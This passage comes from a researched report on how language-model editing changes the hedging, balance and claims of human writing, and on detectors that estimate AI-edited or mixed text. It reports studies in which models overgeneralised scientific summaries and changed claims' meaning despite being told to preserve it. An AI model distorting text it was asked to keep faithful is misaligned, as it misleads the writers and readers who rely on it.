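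The default of objectivity is harder to apply to editing. A resident who pastes in a one-sided letter and asks for better grammar has not explicitly asked for a perspective, although the letter plainly has one. A sensible editor would infer from the draft that the resident wants to keep that perspective. A model that has mostly learned to balance its answers might instead add the other side, much as GPT-5 mini added the benefits of self-driving cars to an essay against them. This explanation of such edits is plausible, but nobody has tested it by training otherwise identical models with and without the objectivity default. Newsroom America also reports that OpenAI acknowledges its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec.

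Training may also reduce hedging, because models acting as judges can give hedged text lower scores. *Style over Substance?* (2026) produced more and less confident versions of 504 scientific papers by varying the hedges and the boosters, which are words that strengthen a claim, such as "clearly" or "proven". GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash reviewed the papers, and all three gave lower scores when hedges were added to the confident versions.

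Boosters didn't reliably raise scores. Removing them from the confident versions made a significant difference only with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which scored the papers higher with boosters, and adding them to the hedged versions lowered all three models' scores. If the models that score answers during training also mark down hedged text, they would train other models to sound confident. But reviewing a paper is a different task from scoring a chatbot's answer, so this connection is a guess.

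### Counting hedges

Researchers usually measure hedging by counting words from a fixed list. *SciZoom* (2026) counted ten entries, including "may", "could", "suggest" and "likely", in abstracts of machine learning and language processing papers from before and after language models came into wide use. Their frequency fell by 22.8%, from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words.

The researchers consider this consistent with models removing hedges from the abstracts, and they limit the claim to their own field. Some of the later abstracts were never run through a model, so the average could understate the effect on those that were. But hedging may have been falling anyway. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Yao and colleagues that found a decline over time and linked it to more promotional science writing. A fair test would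 check whether hedges disappeared faster than the earlier trend predicts.

The choice of words also matters. Uses of the phrase "existing methods often" increased 10.3-fold in the later abstracts, while the growth of the collection alone would account for a 1.68-fold increase. "Often" softens a claim, but it isn't on the list.

*How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (Wu, Ho and colleagues, 2026) cites two larger studies. One, of 17 million papers, described a trend towards "hyperbole" since 2023 in fields such as computer science and engineering. The other, of 15 million biomedical abstracts, found that "potential" was among the words that had become unusually common. A "potential treatment" is a weaker claim than a "treatment", so the words a model overuses can express caution as well as hype.

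Models also hedge less than people when both are trying to persuade. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), people and models gave advice to quiz-takers, and the people used hedging terms about 40% more often. The results for boosters (words that express certainty) were inconsistent, perhaps because the list included common words such as "so", "too" and "well". The models wrote their advice without human help, so the study didn't test mixed text. Anyone trying to persuade also has a reason to sound certain. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that models hedge whatever the task.

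None of these counts compares the same draft before and after an ordinary edit. That comparison would be easy to make and more informative than another survey of published abstracts.

### Summaries that claim too much

Some of the strongest evidence that models remove caution comes from summaries. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) checked 4,900 summaries by ten models for conclusions broader than those in the original scientific texts. The models included GPT-4o, GPT-4.5, DeepSeek and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

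For example, a paper might report that a drug reduced pain among patients in a trial. Rewriting this as "The drug reduces pain" drops the patients and puts the claim in the present tense, so it now seems to cover everyone. The original sentence had no "may" or "perhaps", so a count of hedges would show no change.

Even when told to be accurate, DeepSeek, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26–73% of cases. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared models' summaries with ones written by people. The odds that a summary contained a broad generalisation were 4.85 times as high for the models (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). Odds differ from probabilities, so if 20% of the human summaries contained a broad generalisation, about 55% of the models' summaries would.

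The human comparison suggests that brevity alone doesn't explain the result, since people shorten research too and qualifications are easy to cut. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones in the study, which is a reason not to assume that the problem has gone away. But all ten models are now well behind the current leaders, so the percentages shouldn't be read as rates for late 2026.

Such summaries easily end up in mixed text, for example when a charity worker pastes one into a briefing and edits the sentences around it. Anyone who hasn't read the paper can't tell that the summary leaves out the patients.

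### One claim, five instructions

Wu and colleagues come closest to showing the effect of the instruction itself, because they gave a model claims from the same set of scientific papers and varied the request. They asked gpt-oss-120b, an open model that OpenAI released in 2025, to correct the grammar, improve the fluency, match the style of a particular conference, make the text more convincing to reviewers, or make it more cautious. In every case, they also told the model to preserve the meaning.

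One claim gave the percentages of a study's participants who had finished only primary school, drank alcohol or smoked. The grammar edit added a hyphen and changed "average duration of smoking" to "average smoking duration". The version meant to convince reviewers began with "Notably". In the cautious version, 46.6% became "approximately 46.6%" and 13% became "roughly 13%". These hedges are slightly absurd, since the researchers had counted the participants.

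Wu and colleagues measured the rewording's effect on 11 other models instead of counting hedges. These models checked each claim against a table or figure. Every claim came with two versions of the evidence, one that supported it and one that the dataset's creators had altered to contradict it. Each model judged each pairing ten times, and Wu and colleagues used the share of "supported" verdicts as that model's probability of support.

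The cautious rewrites raised that probability for all 11 models. The average rise ranged across models from 0.018 to 0.062 with supporting evidence, and from 0.024 to 0.090 with contradicting evidence. Hedging therefore also made false claims slightly easier to accept. The rise makes sense if the hedges changed the meaning, because "roughly 13%" is compatible with more tables than "13%" is. It remained after the researchers removed rewrites with hedges in front of numbers or comparisons.

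Asking for a more convincing version had roughly the opposite effect. When the evidence supported the claim, the probability of support fell for all 11 models, significantly for six. A stronger claim needs stronger evidence, so this drop would be expected if the rewrites overstated the claims.

The grammar edits had little effect. When the evidence contradicted the claim, they produced small but statistically significant shifts in six of the 11 models, five of them in the same direction as the cautious rewrites. The largest shift was 0.026.

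Most of these shifts were too small to change a verdict, so they show which way the rewrites moved the claims better than how much the changes matter. A single factual sentence also gives a model much less room to change the framing than an opinion piece does. Four researchers checked a sample of the cautious and convincing rewrites, along with claims into which the model had inserted one typical AI word, and judged that 81.8% kept the original meaning. Only 74.5% of the "convincing" rewrites did, so about a quarter had changed the claim despite the instruction to preserve it.

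### Balance added and balance removed

Opinion writing is less predictable. Two of the examples that Abdulhai and colleagues reproduce from the car essays go in opposite directions.

In the first, a student set out the arguments on both sides, granted that "both sides make valid points", and concluded in favour of self-driving cars. Asked for a general revision, GPT-5 mini kept the conclusion but cut the concession. It also reduced the opponents' four arguments to a remark that the technology is imperfect, and called continued investment "the responsible course".

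In the other, a student opened by saying that the technology might sound like something from *Back to the Future* but was already being tested. Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to expand the essay, removed the film reference and added that widespread use of the cars "presents a complex dual potential". The student's paragraph hadn't mentioned benefits or risks, so the model added the balanced framing.

The researchers picked these passages as illustrations, so they don't show which kind of edit is more common. Both edits make the prose more impersonal, and the first shows that an impersonal argument can still be forceful. Huber and Niklaus found that arguments generally scored higher for persuasiveness after models revised them, although another model assigned those scores and may be biased toward model-written prose.

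The table sets the main results side by side.

| Task | Instruction | Models | Direction of the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essay on money and happiness | The writer's choice | GPT-4o mini (2024) | More neutral essays among heavy users |
| Revising essays on self-driving cars | Revise or expand | GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) | Balance added in some examples, removed in others |
| Rewriting posts on contested topics | Improve, keep the user's meaning | Gemma 3 12B (2025), GPT-5.6 Luna (2026) | Tilt to one side, depending on the topic |
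| Summarising research | Summarise, in some cases accurately | Ten models up to early 2025 | Broader claims |
| Rewriting a scientific claim | Correct the grammar | gpt-oss-120b (2025) | Little change |
| Rewriting a scientific claim | Be more cautious | gpt-oss-120b (2025) | Weaker claims |
| Rewriting a scientific claim | Convince reviewers | gpt-oss-120b (2025) | Somewhat stronger claims |
| Advising quiz-takers | Persuade | 2025 or earlier | Fewer hedges than people use |

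Models hedge more when asked for caution and less when asked to persuade, and their summaries can drop a source's caveats without being told to. The evidence that models are generally neutral is weaker than their reputation suggests. The best evidence comes from one experiment with an older model, in which people chose how much to use the chatbot.

The impersonal tone looks more stable. Pronouns became much rarer both when people wrote with a chatbot and when models revised finished essays, though the same team ran both tests. This tone may explain the reputation for caution, since readers can easily take a paragraph with no "I" and no anecdote for a balanced one.

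Within most of these tasks, the shifts also lean one way, but the direction differs between tasks, so no single correction works for all of them. A developer who assumed that AI-edited text was too hedged, and treated every claim as firmer than its wording, would further exaggerate the claims in the overgeneralised summaries.

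## Detecting edited and mixed text

A developer who wants to keep edited text out of a pretraining corpus, or to correct for its slant, first has to find it. So does a newspaper that bans AI-written letters. They seldom have the earlier drafts, so they turn to AI-text detectors, which work from the finished text alone. (Watermarks help only if the company behind the model added one.)

### Why yes or no doesn't fit

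Developers usually train a detector on human writing, much of it older than ChatGPT, and on text that a model generated from scratch. Training finds patterns of wording that separate the two. The detector then scores each new text and labels it AI-written if the score is above a cutoff. Other detectors skip this training and measure how predictable each word is to a language model, but someone still has to set a cutoff, usually by comparing the same two kinds of text.

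Edited text belongs to neither collection. When a model corrects the two verbs in the 20-word letter about closing the road, 18 words are still the resident's own, so a detector has very little evidence to use. When the model paraphrases the letter, most of the words are new, but the argument is still the resident's. *EditLens* (Thai, Emi and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with a document in which a person wrote one paragraph and a model wrote the next. A paraphrase has no such boundary between human and model text, because both contributed to every sentence.

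*LLM-as-a-Coauthor* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) introduced MixSet, the first dataset for detecting mixed text. It has about 3,600 texts, including human drafts that GPT-4 or Llama 2 polished, rewrote or completed, and model drafts that people or models altered. Most of the 12 detectors tested labelled between 30% and 70% of a given kind of mixed text as AI-written, which is close to chance. Adding mixed examples to the training data improved detection, but adding more purely human and purely generated text did not. When the researchers retrained four detectors to recognise mixed text as a third class, only the largest did much better than guessing.

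In *Almost AI, Almost Human*, Saha and Feizi (2025) tested how detectors treat human writing that a model has only lightly polished. They had five models polish 300 human texts by different amounts, producing 14,700 versions. Most of their detectors wrongly flagged between 1% and 8% of the untouched originals. After an "extremely minor" polish by GPT-4o, the share flagged ranged from 10% to 75%, depending on the detector. In the example they print, a blog entry about moving house mostly gained commas, capital letters and italics for film titles.

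A flag was also a poor guide to how much the model had done. One detector flagged 48% of the texts with a minor polish and 52% of those with a major one. The choice of model mattered more. On average, the detectors flagged 46% of texts polished by Llama 2 7B, an older and smaller model, but only 23% of those polished by DeepSeek-V3. So two students who used AI in the same way could get different verdicts because one had a newer chatbot.

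Saha and Feizi call these flags false positives, meaning that the detector wrongly labelled a human text as AI. Whether the label is wrong depends on the rule being applied, since a model edited every one of these texts. The flag is correct under a ban on all AI use, but it could lead to a false accusation under a rule that allows grammar checks.

Untouched text has no such ambiguity, but early detectors still did badly on it. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, describes a test by Liang and colleagues in which seven detectors flagged an average of 61.3% of 91 human-written essays by non-native English speakers as AI-written. After a model edited the essays, the rate fell to 11.6%.

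### Estimating how much a model changed

EditLens scores how much AI editing a text has had, rather than giving a yes-or-no answer. Three of its four developers work at Pangram Labs, which sells a detector.

The team collected human-written reviews, stories, news and educational web pages from before 2022. They generated an AI counterpart to each text. They also had GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash edit human texts using 303 instructions, ranging from "Fix any grammatical mistakes in this text" to "Make my essay better".

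They then needed a number for how far each edit had moved the text. One method compares the embeddings of the two versions by cosine distance, which is 0 if the lists of numbers point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. The team treated a distance of 0.03 or less as still human, because it could come from a single comma or a corrected typo. They treated 0.15 or more as fully generated, because that value best separated the heaviest edits from the generated counterparts. Distances in between become a score from 0 to 1:

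score = (distance − 0.03) / (0.15 − 0.03)

An edit with a distance of 0.06 therefore scores 0.25, and one with a distance of 0.12 scores 0.75.

A second method counts how many short phrases in the edited text closely resemble a phrase in the original. It ignores cuts, so it would record no change if a model deleted half the text.

To check the measures, three people with long experience of AI text compared pairs of edited versions and picked the one with more AI editing. Their agreement with the cosine measure was 0.67, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. That is good enough to train on, but people and the measure would still disagree on a fair number of pairs.

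Finally, the team trained a 24-billion-parameter language model to predict the score from the edited text alone. Without the original draft for comparison, the result is an estimate of how much AI editing probably changed it. Two identical texts always get the same score, even if a chatbot produced one and a person with a chatbot-like style wrote the other.

Two cutoffs turn the score into labels. For the version trained on cosine distance, 0.039 worked best for separating untouched human text from everything else, and 0.960 worked best for separating fully generated text from everything else. Text that scores between them counts as edited. EditLens sorted texts into the three classes correctly 90.2% of the time, compared with 74.7% for GPTZero, the best rival detector.

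Thai and colleagues also tried the ready-made commands in Grammarly, a writing assistant. "Fix any mistakes" produced the lowest scores, while summarising a text and making it more detailed produced the highest. When experts edited text that a model had written, the score fell in 88.9% of cases, by 0.33 on average, but it hardly changed when a model edited such text.

### Finding the edited words

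Like the edit ratio, an EditLens score doesn't show where the editing happened. MixDetect, the detector by Bao and colleagues, locates the edits by estimating, for each word, whether a model edited it and how strongly.

The training labels come from aligning the original text with the edited version. A word kept from the original counts as unedited. A replacement gets an intensity between 0 and 1, depending on how much it differs in context from the word it replaced, and an inserted word gets 1. A deleted word gets no label because it isn't in the edited text.

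Three numbers then describe the whole text. The scope, Q, is the share of words edited. The intensity, M, is the average strength of those edits. Their product is the overall magnitude:

S = QM

Suppose a model swaps 40 words of a 100-word letter for near-synonyms, and the average intensity (M) of the changes is 0.20. The scope (Q) is 0.40, so S, the product of the two, is 0.08. If the model changes only ten words of another 100-word letter, but with an average intensity of 0.80, Q is 0.10 and S is again 0.08. The first writer probably asked for smoother prose, while the second letter may have a new sentence in the middle. In tests on the texts from Saha and Feizi, requests for heavier polishing mainly increased the scope and left the intensity much the same.

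Bao and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.885 for finding edited words. AUROC is the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen edited word higher than a randomly chosen unedited one. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect detector would give 1.

For sorting whole texts into human, edited and generated, they report a macro-F1 of 0.916. F1 combines precision (the share of texts given a label that deserve it) and recall (the share of texts deserving the label that get it):

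F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a detector finds 90 of 100 edited texts but also wrongly labels 30 other texts as edited, its recall is 0.90, its precision is 90/120, or 0.75, and its F1 is about 0.82. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of the three classes, so a detector can't score well by ignoring one of them.

The large version of EditLens scored 0.904 on this task, so MixDetect's main advantage is that it also shows where the edits are. Both do a little worse on unfamiliar material. On emails, which were not in the training data, MixDetect scored 0.865 and EditLens 0.866.

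MixDetect's score for a model's text usually falls after people edit it. Bao and colleagues ran MixDetect on the paragraphs that professional writers had edited for Chakrabarty and colleagues. A version trained without fully generated text gave 96.8% of them a lower score after editing. On a collection of chatbot answers that experts had edited, the score fell in only 66.5% of cases.

In the professionals' paragraphs, word scores fell by an average of 0.309 in the passages they changed, and by 0.106 even in the passages they left alone. Each word's score depends on the words around it, so a word can be highlighted even if a model didn't write it.

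On the 86 student essays about self-driving cars, MixDetect responded to a model's edits but not to the students' own revisions. The average magnitude was 0.011 both before and after the students revised their essays, and 0.594 for versions edited by a model.

### A different trace from generation

Shan and colleagues tested whether edited text looks like a weaker version of generated text. If it does, a sensitive enough detector for generated text would also find edited text. Three open models produced 273,420 edited texts from about 1,000 human documents, including encyclopedia articles, how-to guides and stories, under 31 instructions. The researchers compared the edited texts with the originals and with about 40,000 generated texts, using 14 simple measures of style such as sentence length and punctuation.

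Generated text stood out on two of these measures. Its type-token ratio, which measures how varied the vocabulary is, was about two standard deviations above the human average, and its entropy was about one standard deviation above. Entropy is higher when a text spreads its usage across many words instead of relying on a few.

Editing raised the type-token ratio slightly (effect size 0.24) but lowered entropy (−0.28), whereas a diluted form of generation would raise both a little. This is plausibly because a model writing from scratch picks every word, while an editing model works on a draft that already has its subject, names and examples.

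Length probably accounts for some of the drop in entropy. Most kinds of edit shortened the texts, and a shorter text has room for fewer different words. Entropy fell most under instructions to be concise and rose under instructions to add detail. It also rose with the one model that kept texts at about their original length.

Shan and colleagues name lexical density, the share of words that carry content rather than grammar, as the strongest sign of editing. But their figures conflict, since lexical density falls sharply in the main result and mostly rises in the breakdown by type of edit.

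The comparison of detectors is firmer evidence that edited text stays close to its original draft on the 14 measures. A simple program using only those measures separated edited from generated text almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.98, but its AUROC for separating edited from human text was only 0.80. When it had to choose among all three classes, it labeled 32% of edited texts as human and under 6% as generated.

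A smaller version of EditLens, built on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, had the opposite strengths. It scored 0.97 at telling edited text from human text and 0.85 at telling edited text from generated text. It processes the words themselves, which the 14 measures leave out. "Notably", for example, was 27 times as common in the edited texts as in human ones, and "consequently" was 21 times as common. Averaging the two programs' scores gave 0.99 for edited against generated text and 0.94 for edited against human text. Editing therefore leaves detectable traces, but a detector trained only on generated text may miss them.

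### What still gets through

How easily an edited text escapes detection depends mostly on how much the model changed. Shan and colleagues ran the smaller EditLens on all the edited texts, each of which was a human draft that a model had edited. They labeled texts scoring below 0.16 as human and those scoring above 0.63 as generated. The table shows the percentage of texts that received each label, rounded to whole numbers.

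| Edit ratio | Labelled human | Labelled edited | Labelled generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 20% | 58 | 42 | Under 1 |
| 20–40% | 14 | 83 | 3 |
| 40–60% | 5 | 78 | 18 |
| 60–80% | 1 | 60 | 39 |
| Over 80% | 3 | 50 | 47 |

Most lightly edited texts pass as human-written, but hardly any heavily edited ones do. A heavily edited draft has a good chance of being mistaken for one written entirely by a model, which is a much more serious accusation in most classrooms. The researchers tuned the two cutoffs to a sample of their own test texts, so a university should expect somewhat worse results on real essays.

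The detector's labels also varied with the kind of edit and the model that made it. It labelled 42% of grammar-corrected texts as human, compared with 3–5% of texts with every other kind of edit. It labelled more than a third of the texts edited for clarity as generated. It also labelled 40% of the texts edited by Llama as generated, compared with 12% of those edited by OpenAI's GPT-OSS.

*SnapJudge* gives lower figures for the same version of EditLens, apparently with a much stricter cutoff. EditLens caught 8% of texts with an extremely minor polish, 26% of those in which a model had polished half the sentences, and 59% to 76% of those in three sets with heavier edits. *Operation-Guided Progressive Human-to-AI Text Transformation Benchmark for Multi-Granularity AI-Text Detection* (2026) had models edit each human document in stages and found that versions from the middle of the process were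 often harder to detect than both the untouched and the heavily edited ones.

Some commercial detectors are far more sensitive to light edits. Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues (2026) report in *IdeaLens* that Pangram's newer detector, Pangram 4, flagged 55% of human essays after a model had made minor corrections and 94% after a rewrite that kept the content. Heavily rewritten text now rarely evades detection, but whether grammar-checked text does depends on the detector and on how many false alarms its user will accept.

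### The price in false accusations

A lower cutoff flags more edited text, but it also wrongly flags more text by people who used no AI. Shan and colleagues measured this trade-off for the smaller EditLens by setting the share of untouched human texts that it wrongly flagged. For example, suppose 1,000 students hand in essays and 200 of them had a model edit theirs.

| Untouched texts flagged | Edited texts caught | Of 200 edited essays, caught | Of 800 untouched essays, flagged |
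|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 76.0% | 152 | 8 |
| 5% | 91.2% | 182 | 40 |
| 10% | 93.3% | 187 | 80 |

Going from 5% to 10% would catch about five more edited essays and flag 40 more innocent students. Even these figures overstate how well the detector works, because most of the edits in the test were heavy. If the 200 students had only corrected their grammar, the detector would catch fewer of them and still flag just as many innocent students.

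Admissions offices must decide whether to treat a detector's "mixed" label as evidence of AI use. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) ran GPTZero and Pangram on application essays written before ChatGPT, so any flag was a mistake. Both detectors rarely labeled these essays "AI". Counting GPTZero's "mixed" and low-confidence verdicts as AI use raised its false positive rate about tenfold, and counting "mixed" verdicts also raised Pangram's rate considerably. An office that acts only on the "AI" label wrongly flags fewer honest applicants but misses much of the mixed text.

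Changing the cutoff doesn't always help. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, had Gemini 3 Flash refine the abstracts of 642 published papers. At a cutoff of 0.5, neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any original from 2013–15, a great improvement on the detectors that Liang and colleagues tested. But Pangram flagged 64% of the refined versions of those abstracts, and GPTZero flagged 38%. For refined abstracts from 2023–25, the rates were 80% and 49%.

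For the recent papers, raising the cutoff from 0.4 to 0.6 lowered the share of refined abstracts that Pangram flagged only from 85% to 80%. One reason may be that its scores tend to be close to 0 or 1, as Thai and colleagues noticed with an earlier version, so few texts score between the two cutoffs.

Karr and colleagues treat the refined abstracts as a stand-in for permitted help. That is generous, since the instruction was to improve the prose and make at least some changes, not just to correct the grammar. Pangram also flagged 15% of the recent originals, from 2% in chemistry to 27% in theology. Some of their authors may have used AI, so these flags aren't necessarily mistakes.

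In the same study, software that disguises AI text got nearly all of the model-written abstracts past both detectors. A student who openly uses AI to polish an essay is therefore more likely to be flagged than one who uses such software to hide that a model wrote it.

The same problem occurs in Arabic. *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (2025) tested chatbots as detectors. GPT-4o identified 99% of unedited human articles as human-written, but only 87% after Llama 3 70B had polished a quarter of the text.

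Schnell points out that a result such as "98% AI-generated" could mean the probability that a model wrote the essay, the probability that the student used AI at some point, or the share of the text that resembles AI writing. A teacher who confuses these meanings could punish a student for something the detector never measured.

### Wording without stance

In August 2026, Pangram labelled a *Wall Street Journal* opinion piece by the investor Stanley Druckenmiller 100% AI-generated. Druckenmiller replied that of course he had used AI. According to Rajendhran and colleagues, the *Journal*'s opinion editor, Paul Gigot, defended the piece by saying that nobody could doubt it was Druckenmiller's genuine opinion. The label and the defence could both be right, because the detector assessed only the wording.

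Rajendhran and colleagues built IdeaLens to identify the source of a document's ideas rather than its wording. It reduces the document to an outline of its points and judges the outline. They tested it on 50 stories that people had written from a model's outlines. IdeaLens flagged 68% of them, while Pangram 4 flagged 8% because the wording was human. When a model reworded human documents, IdeaLens still labelled 95% of them as human.

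This comes closer to distinguishing creator from editor, but it doesn't measure whether an edit changed the writer's position. If a model changes a resident's sentence from "the council should close the road" to "the council could close the road", the outline is nearly the same and the idea of closing the road is still the resident's.

The editing scores are even less help here. In a letter of ordinary length, replacing "should" with "could" would barely change the embedding, and EditLens treats a small enough change as no AI editing. If a model only deletes "perhaps", MixDetect has no word to mark.

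Suppose every replaced word in the 20-word letter has an intensity of 0.3 on MixDetect's scale. Changing "should" to "could" replaces one word in 20, so S is 0.05 × 0.3, or 0.015. The full paraphrase has about 14 new words out of 19, so S is about 0.22. The paraphrase is faithful to the letter but scores roughly 15 times as high as the one-word edit, which weakens the demand.

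## How much published text is mixed

Estimates of how much published text is AI-written vary widely, partly because some count documents and others measure wording.

The more common method is to run a detector on every document and report the share it flags. This works poorly for polished text. Detectors classify many lightly edited texts as human and many heavily edited ones as generated, so a count of "mixed" documents misses some of both.

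The other method doesn't classify documents at all. It treats the words in a whole collection as a blend of human and model writing:

P = (1 − α)P_human + αP_model

Here P is how often a word appears in the collection, P_human is how often it appears in comparable human text (usually from before ChatGPT), and P_model is how often it appears in text from a model. The unknown α is the share of the collection that a model wrote. Suppose "notably" appears once per 10,000 words in a company's old reports, 21 times in model-written reports and five times in this year's reports. Then 5 = (1 − α) × 1 + α × 21, so α is 4/20, or 20%. In practice, researchers use many words and choose the α that fits them best. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) cites studies by Liang and colleagues that estimated model use in scientific abstracts from shifts in word frequency.

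Polishing raises α to the extent that it adds the model's vocabulary. The method can therefore register light polishing across thousands of reports, even if a detector would classify each one as human-written. But an α of 20% could mean that a model wrote a fifth of the reports or that it lightly polished all of them. α also rises if people start to write more like models without using one. Abdulhai and colleagues cite research suggesting that people have begun to use models' language patterns even in speech.

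### Correcting for detector errors

The share of documents that a detector flags is not the share that a model edited. It includes some human documents and leaves out the edited ones that the detector missed. If both error rates are known, a simple formula, the Rogan-Gladen correction, adjusts for them:

true share = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

Suppose a detector flags 10% of a newspaper's letters, and that it catches 60% of AI-edited letters and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. The estimated share of AI-edited letters is then (0.10 − 0.01)/(0.60 − 0.01), or about 15%. Among 1,000 letters, about 153 would be AI-edited, and the detector would catch 92 of them. It would also flag eight of the 847 human letters, for a total of 100 flagged letters.

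The detection rate is hard to estimate because it depends on how heavily people had their texts edited, which nobody knows for published text. If most of the letters had only light edits and the detector caught 40% of them, the same 100 flags would imply a true share of 23%. If it caught 90%, the share would be 10%. The false alarm rate matters most when few documents are flagged. If it were 5% instead of 1%, half of the 100 flags could be mistakes.

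### Recent counts

The table shows recent counts for newspapers, the web and the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference. Only the web figure is corrected for detector errors. All the counts concern wording, so they don't show how many texts argue something different because of a model.

| Text | Number checked | Detector | Fully generated | Mixed or edited |
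|---|---|---|---|---|
| US newspaper articles, summer 2025 | 186,507 | Pangram 2.0 | 5.2% | 3.9% |
| Opinion pieces in three national newspapers, summer 2025 | 3,420 | Pangram 2.0 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| Web pages, August 2026 | 5.1 million, from 2019 to 2026 | Open Pangram and Binoculars | 24%, including edited pages | Not separated |
| Papers submitted to ICLR 2026 | About 19,000 | Pangram | 1% | About 38% |
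| Reviews of those papers | About 75,000 | EditLens | 21% | At least 29% |

### Newspapers

The newspaper figures come from *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025), which studied articles that 1,528 newspapers published online between June 15 and September 15, 2025. Some of the researchers work at Pangram Labs. Pangram's "mixed" label meant that some passages looked human and others looked AI-written. This label fits an article with a pasted-in AI paragraph better than one that a model polished throughout, which could receive any of Pangram's three labels.

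In the *New York Times*, *Washington Post* and *Wall Street Journal*, Pangram flagged 4.56% of opinion pieces for AI text, compared with 0.71% of other articles. About 86% of the flagged opinion pieces were mixed, so mixed text was more common in the opinion section, where readers most expect a named person's view. Most authors whose opinion pieces were flagged were occasional contributors. Political figures, executives and scientists had the highest rates, and the rate for regular columnists was below 0.5%.

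False alarms explain little of this. Pangram flagged only five of 5,029 opinion pieces published before December 2022, or 0.1%. Missed edits are a bigger concern. If Pangram caught only 60% of the pieces that a model had edited or written, the corrected share would be about 7% rather than 4.56%.

Readers seldom learn that AI was used. Russell and colleagues checked 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, and found that only seven authors had disclosed using AI. They found no public AI policy at 186 of the newspapers.

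Counting articles also misses AI text that reporters quote. In one article that Pangram labelled human, a statement about a grant for planting trees at schools praised "healthier, more sustainable learning environments". Russell and colleagues think that AI generated the statement and that the reporter may not have known.

### Web pages

Visokay and colleagues sampled pages from Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive of the public web that many developers use for pretraining. They estimate that a model had written or edited 24% of pages in August 2026 (95% interval 22.9% to 24.4%). The share was 33% for English-only pages and 17% for pages with no English. It was about 30% on .com sites and 6% on .gov and .edu sites. Because the researchers count generated and edited pages together, their estimate doesn't measure how much of the web is mixed.

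Their correction shows why a detector's error rate should be measured on the same kind of text as the estimate. They set Open Pangram, a free version of EditLens, to wrongly flag 1% of the human texts in a test collection. They then ran it on web pages from before 2022, when AI text was rare. It flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. The false alarms clustered within sites, so page templates may have triggered many of them.

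Old pages can't show how many AI-edited pages the detector misses, so Visokay and colleagues took that rate from collections of texts with known origins. The rate for English varied from 66% to 100% between collections. They added a second detector, Binoculars, which measures how predictable a text is, but it was barely better than chance on web pages. The estimate therefore relies mostly on one detector, and its narrow interval depends on web pages being similar enough to the test texts.

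Using the same open detector, the Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* flagged a much lower share, one in ten English-language pages from July 2026. Pew didn't correct for detector errors, but that can't explain most of the difference. The correction would raise 10% only to about 13%, given Pew's false alarm rate of about 1% and the 73% detection rate that Visokay and colleagues measured for generated English text.

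The two teams also selected pages differently. Visokay and colleagues left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, and they seem to have used a more sensitive cutoff, since they flagged more of the older English-language pages. These choices may explain much of the gap, but nobody has tested them separately, so the share for English pages remains uncertain by a factor of about three.

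Both teams found a steep rise, and the share is higher among new pages. Pew flagged 35% of the July 2026 pages dated after ChatGPT's release. But only 10% to 15% of pages in its samples had a publication date, and those may not be typical.

### Papers and reviews at ICLR 2026

ICLR publishes its reviews, so outsiders can study them. ICLR (2025) allowed authors and reviewers to use models if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the result. In November 2025, Emi, who works at Pangram, published an analysis of the submitted papers and their reviews, *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025).

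According to *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows*, 61% of the papers contained no more than 10% AI text, and 9% were more than half AI text. Downes quotes a count of 199 fully generated papers, or 1%.

The reviews had more AI text. Emi classed 15,899 of them, or 21%, as fully generated, and found some AI involvement in more than half. That leaves at least 29% that a model edited or helped write.

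Abdulhai and colleagues give a different second figure. They write that 21% of the reviews were generated, "with an additional 39% of papers" that used models for part of the text. The 39% describes the submissions, because it is what remains after Emi's 61% of mostly human-written papers. The two figures therefore can't be added to conclude that 60% of the reviews involved AI.

When Emi ran EditLens on untouched reviews from 2022, it labelled about one in 1,000 as lightly edited and none as fully generated. However, this check doesn't show how often EditLens mislabels a heavily polished review as generated.

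*Sem-Detect* (Duarte, Tufts and colleagues, 2026) approaches that problem by looking at what a review claims. Its detector splits a review into separate points and compares them with the points in several model-written reviews of the same paper. Models tend to raise the same points as one another, while people raise more unusual ones, and polishing a review mostly doesn't change its points.

On reviews of about 600 ICLR 2026 papers, the two detectors gave very different results:

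| Detector | Generated | Polished | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| EditLens | 24% | 32% | 44% |
| Sem-Detect | 5% | 61% | 34% |

Sem-Detect probably overstates polishing, because it labelled 35% of the human reviews in its own test as polished. It also detected only about 65% of generated reviews when they came from unfamiliar models and prompts. Correcting for those misses would raise its estimate of generated reviews from 5% to about 8%, still far below the other detector's 24%. The detectors may disagree partly because they measure different things. If a reviewer gave a chatbot a list of objections and had it write the review, the wording would look generated even though the points were the reviewer's own. Results from both detectors suggest that models wrote or edited more than half of the reviews, but the split between generated and edited depends heavily on the detector.

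According to its retrospective, ICLR ran two detectors on all the reviews and told area chairs, the researchers who oversee decisions on papers, only about those that both detectors flagged as entirely generated. It didn't want to penalise reviewers who had used a model for the writing but made sound judgements. The retrospective doesn't report how many reviewers disclosed using a model.

### Scores and criteria

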